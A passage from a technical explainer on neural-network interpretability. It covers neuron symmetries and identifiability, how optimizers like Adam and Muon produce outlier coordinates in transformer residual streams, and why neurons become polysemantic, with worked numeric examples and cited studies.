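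$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,w_i, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w_i$ is again the vector that the neuron writes. SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The neuron's activation is the product $\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$.

Suppose a neuron has gate value 2, up value 3 and output vector (1, −1). SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.28 and the neuron adds (5.28, −5.28) to the residual stream. If we flip the signs of both the up weights and the output vector, the up value becomes −3, the activation becomes −5.28 and the output vector becomes (−1, 1), so the neuron still adds (5.28, −5.28).

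Calling such a neuron "positive" or "negative" on an input is therefore a convention. But if two inputs give it opposite signs, the difference is real, because the neuron pushes the residual stream in opposite directions. We can also multiply the up weights by any nonzero number and divide the output vector by the same number without changing the neuron's contribution. Neither change works for the gate weights, because SiLU is not symmetric under sign flips or rescaling.

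Rotations fail here too. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the gate and up values of neuron $j$. A new neuron that mixed the old gate values with weights $\alpha$ and the old up values with weights $\beta$ would have to satisfy

$$\text{SiLU}(\alpha\cdot p)\,(\beta\cdot q) = \sum_j b_j\,\text{SiLU}(p_j)\,q_j$$

for some numbers $b_j$. Comparing the terms that contain $q_j$ gives $\beta_j\,\text{SiLU}(\alpha\cdot p) = b_j\,\text{SiLU}(p_j)$. Wherever $\beta_j$ is not zero, the mixed gate can depend only on $p_j$. It cannot depend only on two different gate values at once, so $\beta$ has a single nonzero entry, and so does $\alpha$. The new neuron is just an old one with its up weights rescaled.

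### Does the function determine the neurons?

The argument so far has a gap. It requires $\sigma(Ax) = B\sigma(x)$ to hold for every possible list $x$ of weighted sums, but most of those lists never occur in a layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, because its weighted sums fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Some other set of neurons, not related to the first by any such $A$, might therefore compute the same function. This is why mathematicians have asked the stronger question of whether we can work out a network's neurons if we know only its output for each input.

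With one ReLU neuron and one input, we can nearly recover the neuron's weights from the function it computes. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 3. The neuron switches on at the bend, and the change in slope is the product of its reading and writing weights. We can't tell whether the neuron reads x − 1 and writes with weight 3, or reads 3x − 3 and writes with weight 1, but these differ only by the rescaling symmetry.

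Sussmann gave the first general answer in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The function such a network computes determines its neurons up to reordering and sign flips, provided that none of them is redundant. This means that no neuron has all-zero incoming or outgoing weights, and no two neurons have the same incoming weights and offset up to sign. In 1994 Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks with many layers. For these networks, the function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, as long as the weights avoid zeros and certain exact coincidences, which almost all weights do.

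*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to identify a network's neurons from the places where its function bends. When the input has several dimensions, each neuron creates a crease in the function along the set of inputs where it switches on or off.

1. The creases of first-layer neurons are flat and run all the way across the input space. The equation of each crease gives the neuron's weights and offset up to scale.
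2. The crease of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer, because one of its inputs switches on or off there. When two creases cross and one of them bends, the bent one belongs to the deeper neuron.
3. The size of the bend gives the weight that connects the two neurons.

The theorem assumes that the creases of every two connected neurons cross somewhere and that the function changes at every crease. It also excludes a set of networks with probability zero. Under these conditions, the creases determine the network's structure and the weights of every hidden layer, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

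Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that only queries a network's output. On small networks, including some trained to recognize handwritten digits, it recovered the first layer very accurately. In the second layer of two-layer networks, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights, as expected where creases do not cross.

Later work concerns how many networks such results cover. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, and the input and hidden layers all have at least two units, there is an open set of weights that the function fixes, at least in comparison with other typical weights. Small enough changes to weights in an open set stay inside it. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, drop the restriction on layer widths and compare with all weights for the same architecture. They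 also count the independent ways to change the function by changing the weights. The maximum over all settings of the weights is the number of weights and offsets minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has an arbitrary scale. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 weights and offsets and six hidden neurons, so the maximum is 19.

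An open set need not contain most networks, though, and Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with additional symmetries also occupy a region of positive volume. A few simple cases show how uniqueness can fail:

- A ReLU neuron that never switches on contributes nothing, so its outgoing weights could be anything.
- If two neurons have the same incoming weights, they always fire together, and we can divide their combined output between them however we like.
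- A neuron that is always on behaves linearly. Take two neurons in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and offsets are all positive. Their inputs come from other ReLUs and are never negative, so neither neuron ever switches off. We can then blend the two slightly and let the next layer undo the blend, just as we did with coordinates of the residual stream.
- A group of neurons can sometimes flip together. For every pair of inputs,

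$$\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)+\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = \text{ReLU}(-x_1)+\text{ReLU}(-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

because the three weighted sums on the left add up to zero. For the input (3, −1), both sides equal 3. But only the first neuron is active on the left, while the second and third are active on the right.

The last case has no dead or duplicate neurons, and it needs all three neurons because the function has three creases. The creases are the same on both sides, so the neurons' axes are too, but the list of active neurons differs. Such exact cancellation is rare, but Grillo and Montúfar show that a similar problem can arise over an open set of deep networks. In these networks, removing any neuron changes the function, but the weights can vary continuously beyond rescaling without changing it. Having no spare neurons is therefore not enough for uniqueness in deep ReLU networks.

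These ReLU uniqueness results also compare networks with the same number of neurons in each layer. A larger network can always compute the same function. For instance, it can replace one neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weights, or add a layer that passes every number through unchanged, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But for most architectures, Grillo and Montúfar find an open set of networks whose functions no shallower network with typical weights can compute, however wide it is.

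The theorems are good evidence that neurons are more than an artifact of how we write a network down, but they should be applied to language models with care. They cover plain networks of ReLU or tanh neurons, without attention or gating. They generally assume that two networks agree exactly on every input, although *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves a version that, under further conditions, requires agreement only on a chosen set of inputs. They do not establish whether two networks that agree approximately must have similar neurons. The image classifiers that Godfrey and colleagues joined together had similar accuracy, but their neurons matched only in part.

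### Neurons and concepts

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky connected nonlinearity with the choice of units in 1986, in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a collection on neural network models of the mind. He compared two descriptions of the same network: a neural description, which lists the activity of each unit, and a conceptual description, which lists the strength of each pattern of activity that stands for a concept.

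In a linear network the two descriptions are interchangeable. Suppose the activity at one step is $a$ and at the next step is $Wa$. If $M$ converts unit activities into concept strengths, so that $c = Ma$, the concept strengths follow the rule

$$c_{\text{next}} = MWM^{-1}c$$

This is also a linear network, in which each concept acts as a unit and influences the others through fixed weights. The network's behavior gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

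With an elementwise nonlinearity, the rule becomes

$$c_{\text{next}} = M\,\sigma(WM^{-1}c)$$

and the nonlinearity acts on units, not on concepts. Let one concept be the pattern (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). If only the second is present, with strength 1, the unit activities are (1, −1), and ReLU turns them into (1, 0). That vector is half of the first pattern plus half of the second. The first concept has appeared from nowhere, as far as the list of concepts is concerned, and no nonlinearity that acted on each concept separately and left zero at zero could have produced it. To predict what happens next, we have to go back to the units.

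Smolensky's argument singles out neurons in the network's step-by-step behavior, because each neuron's output depends only on its own weighted sum, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are especially meaningful.

### Nonlinearities without neurons

Engineers could have chosen nonlinearities that do not favor any axes. Bird compares ordinary tanh with a version that changes only a vector's length:

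$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

This function keeps a vector's direction and gives it a new length that depends only on the old one, so it commutes with every rotation. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and tanh(5) is almost 1, so the function gives about (0.60, 0.80). Along the turned axes used earlier, the same vector is (5, 0) and the function gives about (1.00, 0), which is again (0.60, 0.80) in the old coordinates. Ordinary tanh gives about (1.00, 1.00) if we apply it in the old axes but (0.60, 0.80) if we apply it in the turned ones. The two functions agree for vectors that lie along a neuron's axis and differ elsewhere.

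Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters (2021), in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks*, prove that networks with radial nonlinearities, which rescale the whole activation vector by a function of its length, can approximate a very wide range of functions as closely as desired, given suitable weights. Nonlinear computation therefore doesn't require a nonlinearity that singles out particular axes. In *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025), Bird traces the usual elementwise form to early models of biological neurons and calls the resulting symmetry an underappreciated choice.

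In networks with isotropic activation functions, the hidden units are no more special than any other directions in activation space. Any weight matrix is the product of a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) moves both rotations through the neighboring nonlinearities and merges them into the neighboring matrices, leaving only the stretches. Each unit in one layer then connects to exactly one unit in the next, so a matrix between two layers of 100 units goes from 10,000 connections to 100, and the network computes the same function. In a small image classifier, this changed the outputs by less than a thousandth of a percent, which is consistent with rounding error.

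A question such as "which units feed into unit 17?" therefore has a different answer in each of these equivalent networks. The weights still pick out some directions, as they do in the residual stream. When Bird removed the 50 directions that were stretched least, without retraining, the outputs changed by 3 to 4%. Removing 75 changed them by about 60%. These tests check the symmetry. They do not show that such networks can compete with ordinary ones, and Bird does not claim that they can.

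Bird's 2025 experiments also tested whether the choice of nonlinearity affects what a network learns. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, designed so that only the nonlinearity could favor particular axes. The activations tended to gather into narrow clusters arranged around the neurons' axes with ordinary tanh, but mostly stayed spread out with the rotation-symmetric version. The evidence is largely density plots, which varied, but the same contrast appeared with variants of leaky ReLU, a function that shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them. This suggests that an architecturally privileged basis can lead to a statistically privileged one, at least in small networks. In preliminary measurements, the autoencoders with clustered activations also reproduced their inputs less accurately.

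## Why do trained transformers still have unusual residual-stream coordinates?

In trained transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates differ greatly from the rest. A transformer's equations give no reason for this, because neighboring weights can undo any rotation of the stream. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that in all 32 layers of LLaMA-2, coordinate 1512 stands out in the weights that attention uses to write to the stream. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first one.

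Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to such outliers in 2022, while working on ways to run language models with 8-bit numbers. They found values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate, and suggested that outliers appear consistently only in larger models.

### Ruling out causes

In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues counted a value as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier in a batch of 128 texts, which was enough to study. The kurtosis test, with its random-rotation control, had already linked the heavy tails to the stored axes. They then looked for what made those axes different.

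Elhage and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm causes the unusual coordinates, since it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. They trained a model with a version that does neither. The model performed just as well, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed as with standard LayerNorm.

Another candidate was rounding. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small quantities on separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model had barely changed its loss, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training. To check this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream:

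- In the first model, all layers shared one rotation. The layers therefore computed in one set of axes while the stream used another.
- In the second model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

Both models reached about the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the axes where the layers computed, the first model still had heavy tails, while the second had only slight ones, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers work in the same axes, and the model performs about as well when they don't line up with the stream's coordinates.

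That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam, the usual choice, was the most likely remaining cause, but they did not train a model without it.

### How Adam depends on the axes

The gradient lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of it. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, does this with gradients estimated from small batches of data.) Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight $w_i$: $m_i$ for its gradient and $v_i$ for the square of its gradient. It then updates the weight by

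$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1 (after a standard correction for averages that start at zero), so every weight moves by about $\eta$, however large or small its gradient.

Suppose a neuron writes to a two-coordinate stream, the gradient for its two output weights is (10, 1), and $\eta$ is 0.1. In the axes turned by 53 degrees, the same gradient is (6.8, −7.4). We can compute the update in either set of axes and express both results in the original ones:

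| | Computed in the original axes | Computed in the turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −0.1) |
| Adam, first step | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.14, −0.02) |

Gradient descent gives the same update both times, but Adam moves the weights in two different directions.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof for gradient descent. If we rotate the weights $w$ by $R$ and rotate the loss function $L$ to match, the gradient also rotates by $R$, so the next step gives

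$$Rw - \eta R\,\nabla L(w) = R\,\big(w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)\big)$$

and the whole training run is a rotated copy of the original. The proof fails for Adam because Adam divides each coordinate by a different number. In effect, Adam applies an elementwise nonlinearity to the gradient.

Training usually starts from random weights that favor no direction in the residual stream. If every later step also treats all rotations of the stream alike, all orientations of the finished model are equally likely, and a feature will line up with a coordinate axis only by chance. We can absorb normalization scales into the next matrix after training, but during training each scale is a separate weight attached to one coordinate, so even gradient descent can favor the coordinate axes.

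Adam benefits from some choices of axes. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam working in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together made training take 16% longer, but rotating each unit's incoming weights separately did no harm. Elhage and colleagues also found that rotation left their models' loss unchanged. Together, these results suggest that Adam's advantage does not come from aligning features with stream coordinates.

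### Replacing Adam

A small experiment on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, tested Adam's effect directly. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam ended with an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0) above 100. The same model trained with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients, stayed near 0 throughout. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which would be very expensive for a large model.

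Other optimizers avoid the stored axes without being so slow. SOAP rotates each weight matrix into axes derived from past gradients, runs Adam there, and rotates the update back. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared SOAP with ordinary Adam on 125-million-parameter models. Their version of kurtosis measures how unevenly the typical size of activations is spread over the coordinates, and ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates. Kurtosis fell from 61.4 with Adam to 5.1 with SOAP, while perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80.

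Adam does not produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He et al. removed the normalization layers and stabilized training in other ways. At 7 billion parameters, their model's kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 in a standard model also trained with Adam, and the loss was about the same. Removing only the learned scales from normalization did not help, so the scales cannot be the whole explanation.

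He and colleagues also derive an identity that shows what the choice of axes can and cannot change. Scale the activations so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and let $C_{ij}$ be the average, over inputs, of coordinate $i$ times coordinate $j$. With $d$ coordinates and their version of kurtosis, $K$,

$$d\,K + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = S$$

where $S$ is the average squared dot product between the activation vectors of two inputs. A rotation leaves $S$ alone but can move size between the two terms on the left. For example, suppose every input produces the same two-coordinate vector. If it is (1.41, 0), then $K$ is 2, the coordinates are uncorrelated in this sense, and the sum is 4 + 0. If we turn it to (1, 1), $K$ drops to 1 and the sum becomes 2 + 2.

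When a model gives many inputs similar vectors, the similarity must appear as either a few large coordinates or many coordinates that vary together. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes the similarity into large coordinates because Adam cannot easily mix coordinates, whereas SOAP can. This mechanism is plausible, but the supporting experiments are on image-compression models, and He and colleagues caution that their argument from the identity is not fully rigorous.

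### Muon and outlier-free training

Muon is a newer optimizer whose users, according to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), include the developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4. It breaks the proposed change to a weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation, and then drops the stretches:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\longmapsto\; UV^\top$$

If we rotate the stream by $R$, the proposed change $G$ to a matrix that writes to it becomes $RG$. Muon turns this into $RUV^\top$, which is the old update $UV^\top$ rotated by $R$.

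Rotating the neuron side of an MLP matrix's gradients also rotates Muon's update in the same way, even though the network allows only reordering of the neurons and, for some nonlinearities, rescaling. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) therefore match the update rule to the symmetries of each kind of matrix. The embedding matrix, for instance, allows rotations on its residual-stream side but only reordering on its token side. Their rules gave lower validation loss than Adam in several pretraining experiments.

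Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested how far Muon reduces outliers. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus two design changes | 0.04 |

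The first design change gave each normalization layer one scale for all coordinates. The second added learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding, which can spread large values over many coordinates. Either change alone left substantial outliers. With both, the model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks at full precision, against 41.5 for the Adam model. After rounding to 4 bits, it averaged 37.5, against 26.8 for the Adam model. Park and colleagues then trained the same design on a trillion tokens, and the outliers still did not appear.

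Adam alone therefore doesn't fully explain the outliers. Using Muon for most of the weights barely reduced them when Adam still trained the embeddings and each coordinate still had its own normalization scale. Several parts of training can favor the coordinate axes, so the others may still do so after one is removed.

Switching optimizers late in training may do little to remove the unusual coordinates. A rotation-equivariant optimizer doesn't favor the coordinate axes, so it has no built-in tendency to align features with them or to undo existing alignment. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks but slightly higher on another.

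Training can also penalize large activations directly. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that cuts the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20, and reports performance comparable to a standard model's.

### What the large values do

*S2D* (2026) describes the extreme size of outliers as mostly an artifact of optimization. Qiu and colleagues argue instead that large coordinates serve to control the strength of the others. RMSNorm divides the stream by its overall size, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, the vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, and normalization gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), up to a constant factor. If the third coordinate rises to 12, the length becomes 13 and the result is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two coordinates then reach the next layer at less than half their former strength. Multiplying the third coordinate by a small learned scale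 can remove most of it. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the scale for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most scales stayed near 1.

They tested this on 2-billion-parameter models. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss by 0.259. They then added a small learned gate after each normalization layer, which gave the model another way to adjust the strength of its activations. The gated model, still trained with Adam, had a largest activation of about 430, compared with about 2,800 in an otherwise similar model, and its loss was slightly lower, at 1.951 instead of 1.957.

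These results are good evidence that large values can be useful, but they don't show that the values must lie on single coordinates. RMSNorm's division depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. If the large value lies on one coordinate, a single learned scale can easily suppress it afterwards, but the next matrix could do this for any direction. In Elhage and colleagues' model with one shared rotation, activations were still heavy-tailed along the layers' axes but looked Gaussian in the stream's own coordinates, and the loss was unaffected.

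The same distinction limits what we can conclude from Park and colleagues' excess kurtosis of 0.04. Kurtosis detects large values concentrated on a few coordinates, so it could miss a large component along an oblique direction, which would be spread over all of them. Their model shows that good performance does not require outlier coordinates, but it may still have unusually strong directions.

### Reading signs from the coordinates

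The outliers involve only a few coordinates. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the much broader claim that the stream's stored coordinates already provide a usable set of features. In its account, each coordinate's sign encodes content and its size encodes confidence.

Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through a model by itself and recorded the signs of the coordinates at one layer. For each category, such as animals, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to find the coordinates whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary, then scored every token by how many of those signs it shared. The average AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random nonmember, was about 0.98 across 175 categories and four language models. Flipping a category's signs near the end of the model lowered the logits of the category's words by roughly 5 to 24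 in most cases, while flipping equally many random coordinates usually had much less effect. Untrained models gave far weaker results.

This is evidence that trained models represent these categories and use them. But the experiments have no control in which the stream is randomly rotated first, and sign counting would probably still work after a rotation. Take two vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ and choose an axis at random. The vectors have opposite signs along that axis when the boundary between its positive and negative sides passes between them, which happens with probability $\theta/180°$. Two vectors 60 degrees apart therefore agree on about two thirds of their signs in a random basis, while two perpendicular vectors agree on about half. With 2,560 coordinates, chance would typically shift these fractions by only about one percentage point. So if animal words share a direction,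 their signs will tend to agree in almost any basis.

Several of Nalagatla's other findings fit this explanation. Patterns found without labels involved about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates in one model, and flipping a few coordinates of a category's pattern had no effect. A vote over hundreds of coordinates is close to reading one oblique direction. The coordinates assigned to a category at one layer overlapped with those at another no more than chance, so a coordinate does not keep its meaning through the network. Neurons, whose axes the equations do single out, performed about as well as stream coordinates, which suggests the method is not very sensitive to whether a basis is privileged.

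The best single coordinate for each category had an average AUC of about 0.8. If this figure fell after a rotation, that would be evidence that the stored axes have some meaning of their own. Nalagatla claims only that these axes are good enough for reading features without further training, not that they are the only or best basis.

### A record of training

The stored axes of a trained model are statistically privileged because of how the model was built and trained: which optimizer trained each matrix, how the normalization scales worked, and whether the layers shared the same coordinates. Researchers can still use a large coordinate to find a direction worth studying, even though rotating the finished model would move that direction off the axis.

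## Why might one neuron respond to unrelated things?

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A privileged basis does not rule out such a neuron, because a neuron's weights can add together anything that earlier layers represent. ReLU(cat + car) is as valid a neuron as ReLU(cat). Researchers disagree about why training would produce such a neuron.

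### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation has been superposition. A network can fit in more features than it has dimensions if their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues study this in a network small enough to draw. Its input $x$ is a list of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into fewer numbers, and its transpose tries to recover the original:

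$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. The entry of $W^\top W$ for two different features is the dot product of their directions, which measures how much one feature contributes to the network's estimate of the other. The bias $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes the squared error between $x'$ and $x$.

With five features and two dimensions, the network could give two features perpendicular directions and drop the other three. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, it instead learns to arrange all five directions in a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five estimates are the cosines of the angles:

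$$(1,\; 0.309,\; -0.809,\; -0.809,\; 0.309)$$

The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, but the two neighboring features still get false readings of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 removes these and leaves (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). The bias also weakens the correct signal, and any feature with a strength below 0.309 disappears. Making the columns 1.20 times as long and the bias −0.447 brings a full-strength feature back to 1, but weaker ones still come out too low.

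We can compare these options by adding up the average squared error for each feature when it is the only active one:

| Arrangement | Total error |
|---|---|
| Two features on perpendicular directions, three dropped | 1.00 |
| Pentagon, no bias | 0.32 |
| Pentagon, bias −0.309 | 0.38 |
| Pentagon, longer columns and bias −0.447 | 0.16 |

The negative bias reduces the error only once the columns get longer. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks have both longer columns and a slight negative bias. Without the ReLU, the pentagon with no bias would have an error of 2.50, because the leaks of −0.809 would also add to the error. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

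The pentagon works only because the features are rarely active together. If the first and third features are both present at full strength, each nearly cancels the other. With columns of length 1 and a bias of −0.309, the estimates for both drop to zero, while the estimate for the second feature, which is absent, is 0.309. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together only about 2% of the time, compared with 81% when each is active on half of inputs.

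With two features and one dimension, we can work out how rare is rare enough. The network can keep one feature and guess the average for the other, or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that the estimates are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected errors are

$$\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4} \quad\text{(keep one)}, \qquad \frac{p^2}{3} \quad\text{(store both)}$$

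so storing both is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. This assumes that errors on both features matter equally. When Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of one feature as well as the sparsity of both, they found sharp boundaries between dropping that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

In larger networks, they measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For a feature with direction $W_i$, this is

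$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 2.5 times the numerator, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. When they compressed 400 features into 30 dimensions, many features had values such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) or 2/5 (pentagons). They suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

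### From directions to neurons

The compressed layer $h$ has no nonlinearity of its own, so its coordinates are not neurons and the pentagon has no fixed orientation. In this respect, the toy model resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer.

To see how the same economy could produce a cat-and-car neuron, take an invented layer with four ReLU neurons and six features, in which each feature activates a different pair of neurons:

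| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat faces | 1 and 2 |
| Car fronts | 1 and 3 |
| Paws | 1 and 4 |
| Trees | 2 and 3 |
| Windows | 2 and 4 |
| Lettering | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and paws, which are unrelated, because the layer has only four neurons to represent six features. The next layer can still detect cat faces with $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for a cat face and 0 for any other single feature. But if an image contains both a cat face and lettering, all four neurons are active and all six features seem to be present.

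Giving each feature its own neuron works better when a layer has at least as many neurons as features, or when its features are often active together and would interfere if they shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks with ReLUs on the hidden units could form both single-feature and mixed neurons, and that mixed neurons were more common when features were sparser.

Engineers can also choose a nonlinearity that discourages mixing. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced GELU with a function called SoLU, which multiplies each hidden unit's value by its softmax share:

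$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

SoLU turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), leaving a value on one neuron nearly unchanged. It shrinks the equally long vector (2, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Evaluators looked at 600 neurons from models of up to 50 billion parameters, without knowing which nonlinearity each model used. They quickly found a plausible description for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons.

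Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, as we would expect if the ordinary models had been relying on superposition. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU recovered the lost performance, but it can also undo some of SoLU's effect. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, and when no neuron dominates, LayerNorm can scale that feature back up. Some features may therefore have moved into small activations, where someone reading the neurons would be even less likely to notice them.

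### Accidents at the start of training

A neuron can also end up with two features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied small networks in which a pressure such as a penalty on the weights favors putting each feature on a single neuron. Training starts from small random weights, so every feature is slightly stronger on some neurons than on others. The neuron where a feature starts out strongest tends to take over that feature, and sometimes two features start out strongest on the same neuron.

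If $n$ features are each assigned to one of $m$ neurons at random, an average of $n(n-1)/(2m)$ pairs will share a neuron. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs. In roughly half of them, the two features push the neuron in opposite directions. A ReLU at the output removes the negative interference, so training puts little pressure on the features in these pairs to separate.

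Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of shared neurons, so a wide layer could still have a few by chance. This explanation also predicts that which features share a neuron will vary between random seeds. It is compatible with superposition, but it means that a shared neuron is not by itself evidence that the layer has too few neurons.

### Related offshoots

One standard example that Cammarata thinks has been misread is a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to be spread across neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to be superposition, with the car feature stored in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read, much as the invented layer stores cat faces on neurons 1 and 2. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure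 for superposition.

If that is correct, the circuit is not an example of storage in superposition, because a hidden car feature would be useless if nothing later in the network could recover it. But one failed example is weak evidence about how common superposition is elsewhere.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior might think its triggers were unrelated.

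The strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99 to 100% were in the new one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

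Both results are hard to explain by a shortage of neurons alone. Retraining did not add neurons, so a shortage cannot have been the whole problem, unless the new architecture also left the last layer with fewer features to represent. And if a shortage led to arbitrary packing, the smallest networks should have had the most incoherent neurons. However, the evidence depends on Cammarata's judgment of what is easy to interpret, and an image classifier may need far fewer features than a language model.

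A determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both have a pair of shiny round objects on either side of a central feature. So a convincing test of whether a neuron responds to unrelated things has to check how often people find connections between things chosen at random.

Sometimes a neuron responds to unrelated inputs because it has the same effect in each case. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John".

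Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if we count positive and negative activations separately. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, concerns a different quantity, the number of neurons a model needs for each token, which rises with model size.

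### Interference between weights

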